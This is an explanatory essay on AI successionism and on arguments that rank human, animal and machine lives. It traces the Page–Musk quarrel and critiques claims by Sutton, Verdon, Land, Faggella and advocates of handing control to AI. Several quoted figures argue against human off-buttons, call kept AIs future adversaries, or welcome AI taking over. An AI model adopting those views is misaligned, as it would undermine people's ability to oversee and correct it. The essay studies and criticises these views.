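# Claims that humanity is surplus to an AI future, and the arguments that rank human and animal lives

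## What is being ranked, and the terms of the debate

Some people who build or write about artificial intelligence hold that machines may, or should, take humanity's place. A famous early quarrel over that view took place in July 2015, at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and its chief executive at the time, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life of the future. According to Walter Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

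Page's word, "speciesist", comes from animal ethics, where it describes someone biased towards their own species. Philosophers had developed the charge in defence of laboratory animals, and Page used it in a debate about AI against someone who favoured humans over machines. Arguments over whether human lives outweigh animal lives therefore bear on whether artificial minds could outweigh human ones.

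### The exchange between Page and Musk

Accounts of the evening differ. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report whose sources include two of the guests, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write that Page predicted humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, dates it to July 18 in *Life 3.0* (2017) and remembers Page making a gentler argument, that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party two years earlier, in 2013.

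The harshest version of Page's view comes from Musk's testimony in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded. *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, in The Indian Express, reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk added that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult, which *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports. Musk therefore had some reason to make Page's view sound more extreme, since that made a better founding story. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he lost in May, but the case concerned OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict does not settle what Page said in their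 poolside conversation. No account by Page himself seems to have surfaced. It is fairly safe to credit him with the view that a machine mind could matter as much as a human one, since Isaacson and Tegmark both report it, but the claim that he was indifferent to human extinction rests on Musk's word.

In Isaacson's account, Musk warned that AI systems might replace humans and leave the species irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even in consciousness. Musk said that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this sentimental and asked why a machine's consciousness, if it had one, would be worth less. Musk replied that he was pro-human, though he could have disputed whether a machine could be conscious. That reply is a different defence from his first. An appeal to consciousness would protect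 conscious machines as well as humans, so it is vulnerable to Page's question. Being pro-human avoids this problem because it does not depend on any trait that a machine might come to share, but it offers no reason that anyone outside the species would have to accept.

Musk kept to the second defence for years. Faithwire (2024) reported that in July 2024 he called himself "a speciesist in favor of humans instead of machines". But by October 2026 he thought humanity might count as a success even if its role was to start up a machine intelligence, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

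Wanting humans to survive need not involve any ranking. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone on Earth and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans. He doubts that "specieist" is the right word for this, just as it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. In his view, basic rights to life, liberty and property override any comparison of merits, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors who did not take over by force. Even if one being is superior to another, that does not settle what the superior being may do.

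### Three senses of "surplus"

Someone who calls humanity dead weight in an AI future may mean that humans are not needed, that they consume more than they produce, or that their lives are worth less than what could replace them. Because the same phrase covers all three claims, people can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

Whether anyone needs humans is a question of fact once the speaker has said what for. A bus company that buys self-driving buses no longer needs drivers, but that doesn't show whether the drivers matter, because a thing is needed only relative to somebody's purpose. A retired driver matters for her own sake even if nobody needs her to do anything, and a motorist needs a spare tyre even though it doesn't matter for its own sake.

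The claim about cost compares what people consume with what they produce. Newborns and patients in long-term care consume more than they produce, yet hardly anyone infers that their lives count for less. The comparison also depends on whose interests the economy is meant to serve. If it exists to support people, their food and housing are part of its output. Humans count as a net loss only if some other purpose replaces human welfare, and comparing consumption with production cannot justify that choice.

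Only the claim that human lives are worth less than their possible replacements is about moral worth, and it should be separated from the weaker claims that often appear beside it. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a 2025 press essay about people in AI who take humanity's displacement calmly. The essay describes them as seeing the human body as a slow and fragile vessel, ripe for obsolescence, and as holding that biological consciousness is of no greater worth than a future digital kind. The first view is about performance, while the second is a moral claim of equality, which alone does not favour replacement. If two patients matter equally, a doctor has no reason to kill one to make room for the other. A case for replacement has to add that artificial minds would each count for more, live better, or be far more numerous.

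The definition of AI successionism, the view that AI may or should take humanity's place even if humans die out, explicitly includes a claim of superiority. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes the news site Vox's description of people who believe that AIs could become "our moral superiors". These people conclude that it is wrong to restrain AIs, or even to align them with human values.

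### Five basic terms

Claims about worth are easy to confuse without separate terms for whether a being counts morally, how much it counts, and how well its life is going.

- Moral standing: counting morally for one's own sake at all. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a parked car wrongs only its owner.
- Moral status: how much, or in what way, a being counts, beyond whether it counts. Someone who thinks that a dog and a child both matter, but that the child matters more, grants standing to both and a higher status to the child.
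- Sentience: the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A cat that touches a hot stove feels pain, while a thermostat registers the heat and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing.
- Person: a being with self-awareness, reason and a sense of its own future, of whatever species. A woman who dreads next week's operation is a person in this sense.
- Welfare: how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A toothache lowers a horse's welfare even if the horse pulls its cart as well as before.

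Of the terms in this debate, "person" differs most from its ordinary meaning. A newborn is human but not yet a person in this sense, and a machine or a being of another species could be a person without being human. The species overlap argument also starts from the wide differences in mental capacities among humans. The argument is that no capacity is found in all humans and in no animals.

Sentience is different from intelligence, though the two are easily confused. Chess programs beat every human player, but few people think the programs enjoy playing. Sentience is also narrower than consciousness, the word Isaacson uses in his account of the quarrel. A mind could be conscious but not sentient if it had experiences, such as seeing colours, and none of them felt good or bad. Philosophers widely accept that sentience is enough for moral standing. They disagree more about whether it is necessary,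 since some grant standing to living things that feel nothing, or to agents with aims of their own.

### Where "speciesism" comes from

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a privately printed pamphlet against experiments on animals. He belonged to a circle of Oxford academics who were starting to argue for animal rights, and he put the number of animals used in British experiments at five million a year. Since Darwin, he wrote, scientists have agreed that no "magical" essential difference separates humans from other animals, and if all organisms lie on one physical continuum, they should also lie on one moral continuum. But two points on a continuum can be very far apart, and biology does not settle which differences matter morally. In a 1971 essay, Ryder relied more on an analogy with race. He argued that "race" and "species" are both vague terms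 that sort creatures largely by physical appearance, and that prejudice on either basis is illogical in the same way.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who had known Ryder at Oxford, made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and gave an argument that does not depend on the concept of species being vague. It rests on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which holds that similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them. Racists break this principle by giving more weight to the interests of their own race, and speciesists break it by letting the interests of their own species override greater interests of another. Singer held that the capacity to suffer determines whether the principle applies to a being. He followed the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can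 reason or talk.

Under Singer's argument, preferring a human to a machine could wrong the machine only if it were sentient, because equal consideration protects beings that have interests. Tegmark recalls that Page, over dinner on the night of the quarrel, dismissed the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious as a red herring. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with the accusation of being "specieist" that he made a few hours later. Tegmark takes the word to mean treating life forms as inferior merely because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. This is a fair extension of Ryder's idea if the material is the only relevant difference, but if the machine feels nothing, its lack of sentience is also a relevant difference.

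Writers also disagree about whether speciesism is wrong by definition. Ryder and Singer defined it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species, and the *Oxford Dictionary of Philosophy* (1994) calls it an "improper stance". On these definitions a justified preference for humans is not speciesism, so a critic must show that the preference is unjustified before using the word. Other writers define speciesism neutrally, as giving a being more or less weight because of its species, rightly or wrongly. Page evidently meant the word as a reproach. Musk's "Well, yes" makes sense only on the neutral definition, since people do not usually admit cheerfully to an unjustified prejudice.

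On either definition, ranking one life above another is speciesist only if it is done because of species. Suppose a rescuer saves a human before a mouse because the human has plans, friendships and decades to live, and suppose she would do the same for a mouse that had all of these. She ranks the two lives, but she is not a speciesist. Singer ranks lives in roughly this way, and does not think that giving up speciesism means treating all lives as equal in worth.

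### Pain, death and rights

The claim that "human life outweighs animal life" can mean several things. It can mean that a human's pain counts for more than an equal pain in an animal, that a human's death is worse than an animal's, or that humans have rights that animals lack, such as a right not to be killed for somebody else's benefit.

A single view can give different answers to these questions. Bentham took animal suffering seriously but accepted that people kill and use animals, as long as they avoid unnecessary cruelty. Singer gives equal weight to equal pains, but thinks death generally takes more from a being that is aware of itself and plans for its future. Someone else might agree with him about death and add that animals have a right not to be used. On that view, a firefighter should rescue a child before a dog, but a laboratory may not kill the dog to test a drug for the child.

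Let *h* be the welfare that a being loses through some harm, and let *w* be the weight that its moral status gives to each unit of welfare, so that the harm counts for *w* × *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog loses 10 units by dying and a woman loses 50. If *w* is 1 for both, as equal consideration requires, her death is five times as bad as the dog's, only because she loses more. If the dog's lower status gives it a *w* of 0.1, her death is fifty times as bad. Both views rank her death as worse, so asking someone which death is worse won't show which view they hold. Asking about equal pain will, because a toothache that takes 2 units of welfare from either of them counts for 2 in both under equal consideration, but for only 0.2 in the dog if its status is lower.

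Rights do not fit into this multiplication. If the dog has a right not to be killed, killing it to save five others is wrong even if doing so gives the higher total.

### The shared pattern of argument

Arguments for ranking one life above another often take the same form: A has more of some capacity than B, so A's life outweighs B's. A familiar case for placing humans above animals is that a human has more reason or self-awareness than, for example, a mouse. The same reasoning can be used to place an AI above a human, on the grounds that the AI has more intelligence or depth of feeling. Both debates depend on a further premise, that having more of the capacity makes a life weigh more, because the difference in capacity alone does not establish either conclusion.

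## Who holds that humanity should give way to AI

Views like Page's had been in print since at least 1988, when Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*. Moravec expected machines to become as complex as people within a century and then outgrow them. He called them children because they would inherit human culture, though not human genes. People would live off the machines' work for a time and then fade away, like aged parents, as the machines set out on their own. Moravec welcomed this. He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember nearly everything about their makers. He also described how a person might join them. A robot surgeon would scan the patient's brain layer by layer and reproduce it in a computer, and the patient would wake up as a machine.

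Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that people would go to war over whether to build "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), machines vastly more intelligent than any human. "Cosmists", who see building artilects as humanity's highest task, would fight "Terrans", who would kill to prevent it because artilects might exterminate everyone. He expected billions of deaths before the end of this century. De Garis considered himself a Cosmist, though an uneasy one, and accepted human extinction as a risk of building artilects but did not aim for it.

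The philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that would leave humanity behind. Mind Matters (2026) quotes an essay by a writer named Lê, who reports that Land found something joyous in the thought that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". On Lê's reading, Land cares more about knowing reality, however inhuman that knowledge may be, than about improving human life, and thinks people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Lê complains that many later "accelerationists" drop this conclusion and hope that a technological upheaval will revive conservative human traditions.

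The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. In this view, humans should help that drive along by building advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This position gives no special importance to preventing human extinction, though it doesn't call for it.

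Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, in March 2025, compares AIs to children, as Moravec did. He spoke about this for a press essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", which Slashdot excerpts and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* attributes to David A. Price. Much of the discussion about AI assumes that people should have a button to turn it off, and Sutton asked whether parents would want one for a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

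### The Worthy Successor symposium

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to be more selective about what replaces them. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to take their place. In September 2025 he organised an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, and her article appeared in May 2026.

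People came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Their presence does not show that they or their employers agreed with the premise. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, plainly disagreed, saying he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

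In his own talk, Faggella said that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, and warned against tying "all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". He compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value, and suggested that humans might not be its best carrier. He asked whether people shouldn't let AI spread the flame if it could take it much further and produce bliss and kinds of value that people cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly.

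Vox reports that over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what should become of humans. Some were transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve humans. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI control its own evolution and theirs, and he said only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company was okay "on the cosmic level" with nobody surviving. He thought the human spirit would live on in some sense because developers had trained the AIs on human text.

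### Humanity as a "bootloader"

In *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis uses a comparison with a bootloader to ask what humans are for. A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, then stays on the machine with nothing left to do. Davis takes the comparison from Elon Musk, who wrote in August 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. Digital superintelligence here means a mind in software that outdoes any human at every known cognitive task. Musk repeated the forecast in April 2025, this time without saying he hoped it was wrong.

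Davis reads the later post as partly a surrender and partly awe at a cosmic process in which humanity plays a small but essential part. She argues that being a bootloader is not necessarily bad, because people already do the same for one another, as the immigrants who came through Ellis Island did. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the essay's line "man evolved to mine the silicon" and counts Davis among those who welcome human extinction. But Davis's own comparison allows for human survivors, since a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader. She expects them to have little influence, with carbon-based life "a small footnote in the cosmic story", and grants that they would be right to feel marginalised.

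Musk went further on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collects several alarmed responses in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wrote that Musk had finally made his endgame clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to be describing a successor species.

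Other reports make Musk's position seem milder. International Business Times UK noted that he was still warning about the dangers of AI. On a podcast on 1 December, he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). This is compatible with the October post, which names a condition for success without mentioning what happens to the bootloader.

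People had already disagreed about a long interview Musk gave in February. The News International's *Elon Musk declares himself ‘pro-human’ in recent podcast on AI and future* (2026) presented him as a defender of biological consciousness. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concluded that Musk did not seem so concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also warned that Musk often says false things, which is a reason not to rely too much on any single remark.

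Musk has been more consistent in predicting that humans will lose control. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026) reports that he told The Economist's editor-in-chief in July that humans would probably not be in control within ten years. Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* summarises, in Turkish, what seems to be the same interview. In it, Musk said that this would not mean robots taking over the world, but that humans might be to AI roughly what chimpanzees are to humans, and would no longer make the decisions. He thought the most likely result was extraordinary abundance for everyone, and said that nobody should press a stop button even if one existed.

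### Merging with machines

In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, guessed that people would either act as a bootloader, starting up digital intelligence and then fading into a side branch of the evolutionary tree, or find a way to merge with it. He wanted to avoid the first outcome and thought merging was probably the best case. By merging he meant anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

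Merging differs from succession because its supporters hope to survive the change. Torres notes that Altman signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Musk has said he founded Neuralink, which makes brain chips, to help humanity merge with AI. But a plan to merge may not include everyone, as the biologist on the balcony made clear, and it leaves open what happens to people who refuse.

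### Handover

In a handover, humans survive but give AI control of their future. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could live in perfect comfort under a benevolent AI and still have lost control if the AI chose their civilisation's goals.

Teslo regards *AI 2040* as the most concrete account of a handover. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, published it in July 2026. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) he presents its central scenario, Plan A, as a wish list rather than a prediction. The scenario runs year by year to 2040 and begins with the world heading for a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever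 more capable successors. The United States then makes only good choices, above all setting up a joint system of AI regulation with China. Torres describes the outcome as people willingly handing all power to AIs they trust to be virtuous.

Alexander defended the general idea in *Against Against Handover*, which sets out several versions. Teslo thinks he favours the fifth, titled "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning it reliably had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

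The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a fuller argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. He argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people because developers build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had no such aims. He also argues that AIs could judge hard questions better, and decide faster when technology is changing too quickly for human deliberation. He compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already give power to others.

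His case also depends on how much value would be lost by getting ethics wrong. For example, philosophers disagree about whether adding a happy life always makes the world better, or only if that life is above a certain level of welfare. A future built on the wrong answer might contain only about 1% of the value it could have had. Bentham's Bulldog therefore compares an optimal world, which follows the correct values, with a compromise world, which balances all reasonable values, and an unguided world, which nobody steers towards any particular values. He expects the unguided world if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the compromise world is worth less than a tenth of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the compromise, which would leave the unguided world with less than 1% of the optimal world's value.

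If there are no moral facts, he would have the AIs act like a parliament of the moral theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. A theory that half of people would accept would get half the seats. If there are moral facts, he wants the AIs to look for them, even if the answers differ from what people now believe. This is why he opposes locking in the moral views of the twenty-first century.

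Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for handing decisions over to AIs. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they must have stable preferences, be good at philosophy and remain willing to change their minds. Before they make most of the decisions, they should be far more intelligent than people and should have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Humans might keep the resources near Earth and stay involved in the decisions they care about most, while AIs decide how to use distant space.

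He accepts that humans would be "disempowered in some sense". He answers the objection that this disenfranchises them by arguing that keeping humans in control could disenfranchise far more digital minds. He suggests giving those minds economic and political rights, after which they might make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. He adds that, on some theories, the quality of decisions matters more than who takes part in making them.

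Teslo published her criticism of handover in November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She describes an employee of a large AI lab who sounded resigned to her, as if someone else had already decided what humans would be for. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought nobody could stop it from arriving. His greatest fear was that everyone might die.

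To her, the utopia that supporters describe looks much closer to dystopia. She asks how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would get to consent. Even if it worked as promised, she argues, people would be kept in comfort but would no longer direct their civilisation. She also finds no satisfying account of how they would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

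### Torres's objection to the word "successionism"

Torres thinks that the current attention to "AI successionism" obscures other ways the human species could end. AI successionists would build new minds from scratch and let them displace humans. Many other people in Silicon Valley reject this, but want humans to turn themselves into posthumans through radical enhancement or by moving their minds into computers. In Torres's view, the two camps disagree about which kind of successor should replace biological humans.

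Torres divides the project into two steps, which are to create or become a posthuman species and then to replace humanity with it. People who hold the "replacement view" want both steps, while those who hold the "coexistence view" want posthumans to exist and ordinary humans to live on. Torres considers coexistence wholly implausible, because posthumans would run the world and have no reason to keep a species that was useless to them and used resources they wanted.

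The people Torres criticises describe their aims differently. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", and that the technology carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Altman presents merging as a way for people to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", which Torres takes as a sign that he sees an ethical case for getting rid of them. But Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it soon, and he has called for an international ban on it.

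Alexander's position is less clear. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, he wrote that scientists should have the time and resources to solve alignment, so that humanity can "enter the future with confidence", and that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres counts him as a supporter of extinction, while other readers took him to be defending handover. Alexander himself describes humanity as entering that future and does not say that it should make way for anyone.

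The table sets these views beside Carson's, with coexistence and replacement as Torres describes them.

| View | Fate of humans | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI successionism | May die out | AI |
| Becoming posthuman, with replacement | Some transform themselves; biological humans die out | Posthumans |
| Becoming posthuman, with coexistence | Some transform themselves; the rest live on beside them | Posthumans |
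| Handover | Survive | AI, once humans have given it control |
| AI as a tool | Survive | Humans |

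## The argument that replacement is inevitable or is the universe's direction

Richard Sutton believes that AI will take over from humanity whether or not people want it to. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he defended this with four premises:

1. No government or organisation directs humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
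3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AIs, or to humans who have augmented themselves with AI. Even if he is right, this does not mean that humanity will be replaced. Ordinary humans might live on under AIs that hold power, as in a handover, or the augmented humans might be in charge.

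Sutton said that the four premises "seem clear and sure to happen", and Patel agreed with all of them. But a conclusion that needs several premises is less certain than any one of them. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Sutton used to be less certain. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from before 2016, he said human-level AI was not inevitable, because people might destroy themselves first, and put the chance that it would arrive at about 90%.

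### Testing the premises

Sutton is right that the world has no single government, but his argument also depends on the claim that nobody can hold back a technology without one. Countries have held back human cloning without a world government. Sutton argued in the slides that AI is too valuable, and has too many independent developers, for anyone to forbid it. But only a few companies can afford the chips and data centres that the most capable systems need, so restraining those systems would not require everyone to agree on how to run the world.

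Sutton also wants this premise to stay true. He told an audience in Singapore that people should "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). That advice would be pointless if central control were impossible, and people who ignored it might make the premise false.

He has a better case for superintelligence. He argued in the slides that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually reverse-engineer them. Engineers could then use materials evolution lacked and try changes much faster. This is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible. But whether anyone builds it depends on whether people can agree to stop, so this premise is only as strong as the one about world government.

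The best evidence that intelligence brings power is the position of humans among animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. Among humans the link is much weaker. The cleverest people rarely run countries, because power also depends on property, law, weapons, allies and wanting power. Sutton could reply that superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, so differences among humans are a poor guide. That reply is fair if AIs pursue their own aims against human wishes. If they reliably work for people, their intelligence could increase their owners' power instead.

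Sutton doubts that such an arrangement would last, because he thinks it amounts to slavery. In the slides, he warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a debate in which he said that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. The comparison to slavery assumes that AIs will work against their will. If developers could build AIs that wanted to help people, coercion would be unnecessary, so the danger depends on the AIs' aims.

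### The age of design

Sutton also places AI in a history of the universe. He told Patel that dust led to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life, and that life is now giving rise to designed beings. He called plants, animals and people "replicators", meaning that they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers, Sutton said, understand what they make and can therefore change it faster and in more ways. In the coming age, AIs would design other AIs. He has also claimed that creating such machines is part of humans' role in the universe, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

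The history of the universe could be divided differently. Sutton's own slides list sexual reproduction, nervous systems and language as milestones, and any of these could begin a new age. His contrast between replication and design, in which makers understand their creations, also fits AI badly. In the slides, he noted that the best results in AI have come in the long run from designing only general principles and letting computation and data determine the rest. Engineers who work this way may understand how a system learns without understanding the mind that results. Patel's worry about giving power so quickly to "entities we don't fully understand" is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's account of design.

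### Verdon's appeal to physics

Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, bases his argument on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, disorder). He explains life, evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency. One goal of e/acc is therefore to follow what he calls the "will of the universe" and help this process along.

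Verdon takes the physics from Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation. England, a physicist, studied systems that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, as the Sun does for the Earth. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) summarises the hypothesis as saying that the most likely and lasting states of such a system tend to be those with a history of absorbing exceptional amounts of work and then releasing heat. Particles move at random, and some arrangements happen to absorb energy well. That energy can push the system over a barrier into a new arrangement. Once the energy has escaped as heat, it can no longer push the system back.

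The hypothesis builds on an exact relation derived by the physicist Gavin Crooks. Suppose a system follows some path and releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*. That path is exp(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its exact reversal, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *Q* is 5*kT*, for example, the path is about 148 times as likely as its reversal.

According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, Verdon's claim goes back to *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* by Perunov, Marsland and England (2014). They used Crooks's relation to compare two outcomes, A and B, that could develop from the same starting point. With a few simplifying assumptions, they obtained:

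ln(P_A / P_B) = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements belong to an outcome, and R is the probability of going back to the start. Ψ is the average heat released in reaching the outcome, in units of *kT*, and Φ corrects for fluctuations in that heat. So if the other terms are equal, the system is more likely to reach the outcome that releases more heat on the way.

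The other terms often aren't equal, because a change that releases more heat is generally harder to reverse, which lowers R. For example, if A releases 3 units more heat than B, but the system is twenty times less likely to return from A, the two effects almost exactly cancel, because ln 20 is about 3. Perunov and colleagues argued for a general tendency and wrote that driven systems "can favor" organised states of this kind. This is a much weaker claim than that the universe exponentially favours them.

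Gerald Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" because its link to real physical systems is unclear. He points out that a path which absorbs work is favoured over its own reversal, but not necessarily over other paths from the same starting point. A boulder that has rolled down a mountain is very unlikely to roll back up, but we can't infer from this which side it will roll down. Marsh also describes a simulated chemical reaction in which England and two colleagues found that absorbing a lot of work led to states that were worse at absorbing it. This is hard to reconcile with Verdon's expectation that matter will get better at capturing energy. Verdon forecasts what a system will do next, whereas England's hypothesis is about how much work it absorbed on its way to a state.

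*Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) says that experiments on self-organising biomolecules have supported the hypothesis. But in the quantum system the paper models, the best self-organisation does not always require the most work. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) reports results that support the hypothesis but treats its generality as an open question. Physicists also dispute a related idea, that systems far from equilibrium maximise the rate at which they produce entropy. According to *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), some have published attempts to disprove it, and its defenders answer that the counterexamples lie outside its scope.

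Even a well-established version would not single out intelligence, since a forest fire releases energy much faster than a living forest does. England also derived an upper limit on how fast replicators can grow, and *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that releasing more heat allows faster growth. Because this is only an upper limit, a replicator that releases more heat need not grow faster. Verdon nevertheless says that nobody needs to worry about intelligent "zombies" without consciousness, because conscious minds would have a thermodynamic advantage. He gives no calculation for this, and no term in the equation represents consciousness.

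### Capital as the agent

Verdon describes capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow, and credits Nick Land with emphasising the idea. Land's own version is much bleaker. His essay "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity.

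The argument behind this image starts from a feedback loop in which profit pays for machines and machines produce more profit. Firms that stop investing lose to firms that don't, and people's work, habits and desires change to suit production. Land therefore treats capital and technology as the agent in history, and humans as material it uses for a time. Once machines can do everything people do, the loop can continue without humans.

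But owners, customers, courts and governments keep that loop going, and they have aims other than increasing capital. Land could reply that their aims make little difference, because competitors will replace anyone who opts out. This is a serious point about individuals acting alone, but it is weaker when people act together. A nineteenth-century mill owner who refused to employ children risked losing business to owners who did. Parliament solved the problem by restricting child labour for all mill owners.

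### The tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, offer a more ordinary economic determinism. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain, and say that any barriers people put up only delay the water. They think AIs that fully replace human workers are inevitable, because a robot that can clean a room by itself is much more useful than a tool that still needs a person there.

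Barnett and colleagues conclude that people discover a "tech tree" whose branches they did not choose. Much of their evidence concerns the order in which inventions appear. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, money, tax officials and a professional army, though their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years.

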